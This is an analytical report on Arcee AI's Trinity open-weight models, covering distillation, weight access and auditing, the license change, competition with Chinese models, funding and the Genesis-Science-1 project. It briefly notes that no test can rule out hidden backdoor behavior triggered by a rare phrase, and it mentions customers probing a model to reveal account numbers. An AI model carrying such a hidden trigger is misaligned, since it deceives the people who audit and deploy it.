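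This works best for narrow jobs that a company does often and can check easily. An invoice has a supplier, a date and a total, so a simple program can catch many mistakes. The larger model is more useful when requests vary widely or a job takes many unpredictable steps. The insurer might use Mini for routine letters and send disputed claims to Large. Arcee similarly used Mini to run a tool that searched social media for comments about Trinity.

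Reinforcement learning has also made small models more capable. According to TBPN Digest, Atkins said companies could train a model with 100 million parameters to match one with 5 or 6 billion from a few years earlier. That can only apply to particular tasks, since a model that small can store much less general knowledge.

This is good for customers but awkward for Arcee's bet on Trinity Large. If a company buys a customized Mini, the large model may have contributed only the training examples. The small model doesn't have to be Arcee's either, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B both scored higher than Trinity Large on general tests and fit on one processor.

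### What a customer can do with the weights

A company that has the weights can run any test it likes, as often as it likes, without the developer knowing. A bank, for example, can try to trick the model into revealing account numbers. With a closed model, the supplier sees every request and can block some of them.

A company can also record which four experts each router picks, or change some of the model's internal numbers and see how the answer changes. These measurements are precise but often hard to interpret. For example, knowing that expert 112 handled the word "claim" doesn't explain why the model rejected a customer's claim.

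Companies can also control which version they use. Arcee AI promises that its models are "permanent and portable," with no forced upgrades. A hospital that spends six months testing a model can keep using exactly that version, whereas the supplier of a closed model may retire it. But an old version's knowledge goes out of date, and newer models overtake it. Lambert expected Trinity Large to have little relevance within a year.

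Finally, the company can keep its data on its own machines. Atkins said customers who host models themselves usually do so for privacy, security or legal reasons, such as American rules on health records. Running the model in-house doesn't by itself protect all the data, because an agent that uses an outside search engine sends it queries that may include a patient's name.

The weights don't show which documents Arcee trained the model on, who owned them or what DatologyAI filtered out. A publisher could prompt the model to continue one of its articles, and an exact continuation of several paragraphs would be strong evidence that the article was in the training data. But the article may have been there even if the model can't reproduce it, because models don't memorize most of their training text. No existing test can prove that a model has no hidden behavior that appears only in response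 to a rare phrase.

Sirovatka and colleagues write that businesses often need to know where a model's data came from, and benefit from not relying on "opaque third-party checkpoints." Yet Trinity is a third-party checkpoint for everyone except Arcee. The technical report says how much of Trinity's training data is curated web text and how much is synthetic, but it doesn't list the documents. DatologyAI calls Trinity the strongest "fully open" reasoning model built in the United States, which is misleading if a reader expects the data to be open too, as OLMo's is.

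### Whether TrueBase allows an audit

VentureBeat wrote in January 2026 that TrueBase lets companies in highly regulated industries "perform authentic audits." The argument is that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can hide what a model learned earlier, so an auditor should look at a copy from before those stages.

TrueBase does help with this. Suppose the insurer worries that its model treats claimants differently depending on their names. An auditor could give all four checkpoints the same unfinished letters, changing only the name, and measure how likely each checkpoint is to continue with "denied." If the difference appears in Thinking but not in Base, Arcee's post-training probably introduced it. If it appears in Base but not in TrueBase, it probably came from the last 7 trillion tokens. The auditor couldn't make these comparisons with a closed model, or with an open one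 released only in its final form.

If the difference is already in TrueBase, the auditor can't trace it further. The cause could be a few websites, a bias common to the whole web or something the rewriting models introduced, and only someone with the training data could investigate.

VentureBeat also exaggerated when it described TrueBase as showing what a model learns "from raw data alone." About 8.3 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in Trinity's dataset were synthetic, and the second and third stages of training accounted for only 7 trillion tokens in total, so at least 1.3 trillion of the first stage's tokens must have been synthetic. TrueBase therefore learned partly from text that other language models wrote, and may have picked up some of their habits.

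Auditing TrueBase also can't replace auditing the model the insurer uses. Arcee trained Thinking for months beyond TrueBase, and the insurer then trained it again. A regulator will mainly want to know how the finished system treats the insurer's customers. TrueBase can help explain a problem in that system, but "audit" suggests checking the records behind the model, which Arcee's customers don't have.

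### The change of license

Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0, a license written for software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material, as long as they pass on a copy of the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. It also gives users a license to any patents the contributors hold on the work. A user loses that patent license if they sue someone for patent infringement over the work. A company that adapts the model can keep its own version private.

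By August 2026, Arcee had moved Trinity to the OpenMDW-1.1 license, so AI Engineer's September listing under that license is correct. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announced the change for the whole family, including models Arcee had already released. Some pages, such as NVIDIA's customer story, still list the license as Apache 2.0. Anyone who downloaded Trinity under Apache can keep using that copy on the old terms, because the Apache license is irrevocable.

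The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, publishes the new license, OpenMDW. Dolan submitted it on August 13 to the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licenses meet its definition of open source. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) explains that a model release can include weights, documents, data and software, and that licenses written for software may not clearly cover all of them. OpenMDW covers everything in the release under one set of terms, but it doesn't require the developer to include the training data.

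| Question | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sell products based on the model? | Yes | Yes |
| What must it include when it passes the model on? | The license, existing notices and a record of changed files | The license and existing notices |
| Which lawsuits over the material end the user's rights? | Patent lawsuits | Patent or copyright lawsuits |
| Which rights does the user lose? | Patent rights only | All rights under the license |
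| Does it mention the model's output? | No | Yes, and places no restrictions on it |

For most customers, the two licenses are almost the same in practice. The explicit freedom to use the output helps with distillation, since some suppliers of closed models restrict how customers may use the answers.

The rule on lawsuits matters more to companies that own a lot of text. Suppose a newspaper uses Trinity, finds that the model can recite its articles, and sues Arcee, claiming the model infringes its copyright. Under OpenMDW, the newspaper would lose its right to use Trinity, unless it sued in response to a similar lawsuit against it. A copyright claim would not have this effect under Apache. A later message in the *For Approval* discussion defends the clause by noting that several approved licenses, including Mozilla's, also end more than patent rights when a user sues.

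OpenMDW also makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model and for investigating anything built into it. Apache likewise offers no guarantee against infringement, so customers lose little from the change. But it weakens Arcee's argument that Trinity suits companies with strict rules about data, because those companies must accept responsibility for training data they can't see. A large customer could ask Arcee for a written guarantee in a paid contract, which would be a good reason to pay for a model it can download for free.

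### American and Chinese open models

McQuade told VentureBeat in January that the large organizations Arcee spoke to "were unable to use Chinese based architectures." Taken literally, this would rule out Trinity too. Sirovatka and colleagues say its expert layers follow a DeepSeek design and much of its method for splitting text into tokens comes from DeepSeek-V3. The customers presumably object to weights trained by a Chinese company, but not to models that draw on published Chinese research.

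The stronger reasons for preferring an American model are legal and commercial. An American customer can question Arcee's staff, sign a contract with Arcee under American law and sue if Arcee breaks it. The customer also avoids the risk of having to replace a Chinese model if a regulator or a major client forbids it. Data security and the ability to inspect the weights are weaker reasons. A Chinese model running on a company's own servers doesn't send data to China just because a Chinese company trained it, and the company can test and study GLM's weights in the same ways as Trinity's.

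Open models in general are in demand but bring in little money. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that open-weight models processed 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's marketplace in August but received 14 percent of the estimated spending. If closed models accounted for the rest, their tokens cost nearly eight times as much on average. Vercel's customers are mainly software developers, so the figures may not apply to banks or hospitals.

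Large companies were moving more slowly. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said open-weight models were one of the top three subjects his clients raised, but he didn't yet see large-scale use. Arcee wants customers in regulated industries, so its market could be healthy even if most companies never host a model.

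But the companies Kulp describes were mainly interested in Chinese models. SmartBear, an American software company, was testing whether it could save money by sending some of its requests to open models. Its head of AI, Fitz Nowlan, had followed the progress of the Chinese ones and liked their low cost and speed. He also wanted to avoid depending on a supplier that might launch a competing product. Trinity offers the same independence, but by August it was neither the cheapest open model nor one of the best.

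Arcee's position would improve if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights. VentureBeat reported in April that some had started to return to closed models. But Moonshot and Z.ai continued to release strong open models that summer, and Arcee sold access to them.

The US government is a more promising customer, since it has stronger reasons than most companies to avoid Chinese technology. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, lists Arcee as a partner in its work on open models. The program connects 17 national laboratories, which have their own scientific data and powerful computers and are among the few organizations that could make good use of TrueBase. Garfinkle reported in September that Arcee would spend part of its new funding to expand this partnership. The program was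 still accepting other partners, and neither account gives the value of Arcee's work.

Companies that insist on an American model have other choices. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored far higher than Trinity, and Dolan lists it under the same license. Google's Gemma 4 31B also scored higher and takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits, less than a tenth as much as Trinity. Neither Nvidia nor Google depends on selling models to small groups of business customers, so both can afford to give theirs away. Arcee can no longer count on being the only American supplier, but it can offer these customers closer attention and more knowledge of how to retrain its own model.

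## Raising money for the next model

By McQuade's percentages, Trinity Large left Arcee with about $10 million. After the estimated cost of Thinking's post-training, and with salaries at the $750,000 a month assumed earlier for the whole staff, that would have lasted seven to nine months from Preview's release in January 2026, until September or October. Income from customers would have made the money last longer, but hosting Preview for free used some of it.

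Trinity was unlikely to fund its successor, because token sales were tiny and the model was quickly becoming outdated. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Trinity. Flybridge, a venture firm that invested in Arcee's seed round and Series A, treats K3 as good news for open models in *Paying Twice for Intelligence*. It estimates that open models are now only weeks behind closed ones, down from years. But this rapid progress hurts Arcee, which has to pay for a new model before the old one has earned back its cost.

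### The refusals

On August 2, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that American developers of open-weight models were having trouble raising money. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* quotes McQuade on how leading venture capital firms responded when he tried to raise more for Arcee: "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no." According to 凤凰网科技, he thought he had spoken to nearly every fund that was calling for American open models on X.

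Many investors doubted that a company could earn much from models it gives away, and Arcee had little evidence to change their minds. Its last published revenue was $2 million, in 2024, and it had since dropped most of its customer work. In a discussion published by SaaStr (2026), the venture investor Rory O'Driscoll predicted that open-weight models would process most tokens while the leading closed models kept most of the revenue. Vercel's figures for August show the same pattern.

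Joe Floyd, a partner at Emergence Capital who helped Arcee look for money, told the Journal that other investors kept giving the same excuse, that they didn't want Arcee to succeed because it would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Floyd's account is secondhand, and his firm owns part of Arcee. An investor who thought Arcee was weak might also have found it more polite to cite a conflict of interest.

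Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites PitchBook data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026. O'Driscoll said no venture firm owns more than 1 or 2 percent of either company, but he valued each at about $1 trillion, which makes a 1 percent stake worth about $10 billion. If a firm with such a stake had also bought a tenth of Arcee for $24 million, and Arcee's value had then risen to $1 billion, the firm would have gained $76 million. A fall of less than 1 percent in the value of its larger stake would have erased that gain.

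Refusing to fund Arcee does little to protect such a stake, though, because Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are already free to download. Arcee would add to the threat mainly by winning customers who refuse to use Chinese models. The threat may also be smaller than investors fear. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, an Axios writer suggested it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had gone all-in on the big labs. He now admits that OpenAI and Anthropic have massively increased their revenue since then.

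Arcee might have struggled to raise money even with a closed model. Harry Stebbings, another investor in the SaaStr discussion, said new AI labs were out of favor with every investor he talked to. Some companies that work on open models found backers. Prime Intellect, which rented Arcee its cluster, raised $130 million in a round led by Radical Ventures that included Nvidia's venture arm. But Prime Intellect also rents out processors, so its investors didn't have to believe that a company could support itself with free models.

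### The Series B

When the Journal's article came out, Arcee expected to close a new round soon. It announced its Series B on September 16, a little over six weeks later. Garfinkle reported that investors valued Arcee at $1 billion before adding their own money. Arcee did not disclose how much it raised, but a source told her it was at least $150 million, three times what the company had raised before.

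The added $150 million brought Arcee's valuation to $1.15 billion, and the new shares made up 13 percent of the company. This is consistent with Dina's report that Arcee announced a valuation of more than $1 billion.

The earlier valuation of $240 million probably dates from the July 2025 round. If that valuation included the money raised in the round and Arcee issued no other shares in between, a stake worth $10 million then was worth about $42 million before the Series B.

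Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital led the round. Microsoft's M12, AI10 Ventures, Hitachi, IAG, Prosperity7 and Wipro also took part. At least five of the nine already had a stake in Arcee. Emergence had led the Series A, and M12, Hitachi's venture fund, Prosperity7 and Wipro had joined the July 2025 round.

The investor list fits McQuade's complaint about leading venture firms. Vista is a private equity firm, several of the others invest for large companies, and Emergence had backed Arcee since 2024. Existing shareholders know a company well, but they benefit on paper when its valuation rises. Vista and Cambium were not among the investors Arcee named in 2025, so their participation is better evidence that outsiders accepted the valuation.

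Vista may also bring customers. It specializes in business software companies, and Garfinkle reported that Arcee would work extensively with those Vista owns. These companies could build adapted versions of Arcee's models into their products. If fifty of them each paid $200,000 a year, about what Arcee's earlier customers may have paid, Arcee would take in $10 million a year. Those contracts would be weaker evidence of demand than contracts with unrelated companies, because Vista would have a reason to encourage them.

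### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee's next big project is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), an open-weight model for scientific research that it announced with the Department of Energy on July 22, 2026. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model, about two and a half times the size of Trinity Large, built on the next generation of Trinity. It is meant for jobs such as updating old scientific code or working out why a simulation stopped halfway. The model will run inside a controlled system that records each command, code change and dataset, and people will approve decisions about safety, publication and computing time.

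Arcee will provide the computing power for training, even though the department's national laboratories have some of the most powerful computers in the world. The company will also prepare the data, train the model and release it, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Scientists at the laboratories will supply research material, define tasks and judge the results.

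Neither the two announcements nor the project website of the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) mentions any payment to Arcee. On the published terms, GS1 is an expense for Arcee, not a source of income. In return, the company gets scientific data, expert testing and a well-known partner. In early September, the department still listed Arcee as the only partner in its open-model program.

It is unclear whether Arcee had the processors in July. It wrote in one announcement that it "has secured the compute" and in the other that it "will secure" it. It also invited other companies to offer more training capacity. Arcee probably had only a few million dollars left that month, so it could hardly have paid for the whole run in advance. It may have agreed to pay after the Series B, or a supplier may have given it credit.

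Arcee has not published GS1's active parameter count or the amount of training text, but Trinity Large allows a rough estimate of the cost. If GS1 is equally sparse, it uses about 33 billion parameters per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens with the same efficiency would take about 4.1 million B300-hours, costing about $16 million at $4 an hour, or $31 million at Verda's later price of $7.50. Tripling those amounts to cover staff, data and experiments gives $49 million to $92 million, so $150 million would pay for one to three such projects.

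The schedule was also tight. Arcee promised to release GS1 "later this year," along with a technical report and public demonstrations. The department accepted applications to supply pre-training data until August 14, with the data due by August 28 and post-training material by September 14. On a cluster the size of Trinity's, 4.1 million GPU-hours would take 84 days. A run that began on September 1 would end in late November, leaving about five weeks for post-training. Arcee spent two months on that stage for Trinity-Large-Thinking. It would have more time if it used a larger cluster, or if it started early and added the outside data near the end of the run.

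In late November, about five weeks before the end of the year, Arcee's Trinity page still listed only Nano, Mini and Large, so the next-generation Trinity that GS1 depends on had apparently not come out.

GS1 will also face more American competition than Trinity Large did. In August, a news brief alongside The Information's *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World’s Best Open-Source AI Models* reported that Meta would open-source its flagship model, Muse Spark 1.2. Arcee had started training its own models partly because Meta had retreated from open weights. Nvidia was working on a trillion-parameter open model, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

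### How likely success had to be

A simple calculation shows what chance of success would have justified the bet in July 2025. Suppose Arcee was worth $240 million if it kept adapting other developers' models. Suppose also that success would make it worth $1 billion, and that failure would leave it worth only the $10 million in the bank. If p is the chance of success, the bet breaks even when its average result equals the value of staying put (amounts in millions of dollars):

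p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 10 = 240

p = (240 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 10) ≈ 0.23

So the bet was worth more on average than staying put if its chance of success was above 23 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the three values, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Staying put | Success | Failure | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $240 million | $1 billion | $10 million | 23% |
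| The old business was already fading | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 million | 9% |
| Investors are less keen on open models | $240 million | $500 million | $10 million | 47% |
| A larger company pays for the team after a failure | $240 million | $1 billion | $100 million | 16% |

Arcee would probably have been worth less than $240 million if it had kept adapting existing models. McQuade said the old income was neither repeatable nor sustainable, and good American models to adapt were becoming scarce. The investors who set that valuation may also have been paying partly for the models Arcee planned to train.

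Success also required Arcee to train a good model and investors to then pay for the next one. If the chance of a good model was 60 percent and the chance of funding after that was 40 percent, the chance of both was 24 percent, barely enough to justify the bet. The refusals suggest that funding was far from certain even after Arcee had trained a good model.

With a 30 percent chance of success, Arcee's bet would have been worth $307 million on average, $67 million more than not making it, but it would still probably have failed. A venture firm with forty companies can accept those odds because a few big successes pay for the failures. The same odds could frighten Arcee's founders and employees, who had only one company or job each and couldn't spread the risk.

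### What the valuation leaves open

Investors paid perhaps $150 million for about 13 percent of Arcee, and the $1 billion valuation comes from pricing every other share at the same rate. That may overvalue the older shares, because new investors often get extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold. Arcee can spend the new money on processors and staff, which gives it more time to find a profitable business. For the new investors to make five times their money, Arcee must be worth about $5.8 billion, even if it never issues another share.

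The valuation also can't show how much Trinity added to the company's worth, because investors became much more interested in open models that summer. Three weeks before the Series B, Nolan (2026) covered reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, another company in the field, for $12.9 billion. In the SaaStr discussion, Jason Lemkin put Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million, so Nvidia was paying about 86 times revenue. At that multiple, Arcee would need less than $12 million in revenue to be worth $1 billion. Lemkin couldn't justify the price of Hugging Face, but he thought owners of companies that benefit from open models would never have a better time to sell.

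Trinity was probably still necessary. When Arcee announced GS1, it said it could deliver the model quickly because of its experience with Trinity. The Department of Energy would have had little reason to choose a company that had never pre-trained a large model, and that partnership probably helped with investors too. But Trinity can't account for the whole $760 million increase. Separating its effect from that of the timing would require comparing Arcee with a similar company that raised money in September 2026 without having trained its own model.

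### Startups with more money

Arcee's main American startup rivals had far larger budgets. 凤凰网科技 reported in August that Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion, and that Nvidia had invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first round, in July 2025.

| Company | Funding | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee AI | About $50 million before the Series B, then at least $150 million | Trinity Large Preview, January 2026 |
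| Reflection AI | More than $2 billion by August 2026 | Beam, October 2026 |
| Poolside | Sought $2 billion in late 2025 but missed its deadline | Laguna XS.2, then Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2 billion in its first round | Inkling, July 2026 |

Arcee released a large open model six months before Thinking Machines and nine months before Reflection, with about a fortieth of either company's money. That is impressive, but Arcee didn't necessarily get forty times as much for each dollar. Inkling uses about three times as many parameters per token as Trinity Large, and its developer didn't have to spend its entire $2 billion on one model.

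Poolside had a much larger budget than Arcee and still needed another round. Dataconomy's *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round* (2025) reported in October that the company was raising money. According to a letter to investors quoted by TNW, Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. It didn't raise the money in time and lost the cluster, which had about twenty times as many processors as Arcee used for Trinity Large.

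According to the letter, Poolside could have built a model to rival the best with 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips, but the next generation would need a cluster far more than ten times as large. Poolside did release open models, though the first, Laguna XS.2, was small, with 33 billion parameters according to Distill Intelligence's *Poolside announces deployment on Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA*.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside had used to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and agreed to invest $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors. Stebbings, an early investor, said he would make roughly 15 times his money. O'Driscoll thought Poolside had been right about the market and had carried out its plan well, but couldn't raise enough capital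 to continue.

Poolside's investors therefore did very well even though its plan failed. If Arcee's investors could have counted on a similar rescue, the $10 million assumed for failure was much too low. But Nvidia already owned part of Poolside and wanted engineers for its own open models. Few startups have a shareholder with that much cash and such a direct use for their staff.

O'Driscoll was more pessimistic about companies like Arcee, saying that only four or five companies in the world could finance a model equal to the best and that other startups would run out of capital as Poolside had. The $150 million Series B doesn't disprove this, since it is less than a tenth of what Poolside failed to raise. McQuade is counting on efficiency. He told Garfinkle that Arcee could "comfortably say we're the most efficient lab in the world," but the comparison with DeepSeek-V3's training costs doesn't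 support that claim. Still, by training models that need little computation, Arcee may catch GLM Flash, McQuade's stated target, without the money needed to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

All four companies in the table are well known, which makes bets like Arcee's look safer than they are. A startup that spends most of its cash on a model that doesn't work is likely to close or change its business without much publicity. Even Poolside's missed deadline received little attention at first. In October 2025, the news was that Poolside might raise $2 billion, and the letter explaining what had gone wrong became public only with the Nvidia deal.

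Suppose twenty startups, each worth $240 million, had made the same bet as Arcee with only a 10 percent chance of success. On average two would succeed, and there is an 88 percent chance that at least one would. With two successes worth $1 billion each and eighteen failures worth $10 million each, the twenty would be worth about $2.2 billion together, compared with $4.8 billion if none had made the bet. Journalists would want to interview the founders of the two successes, and someone who read only those interviews would think the bet was a good one. To estimate the odds, an investor would also need to know how many startups had failed.
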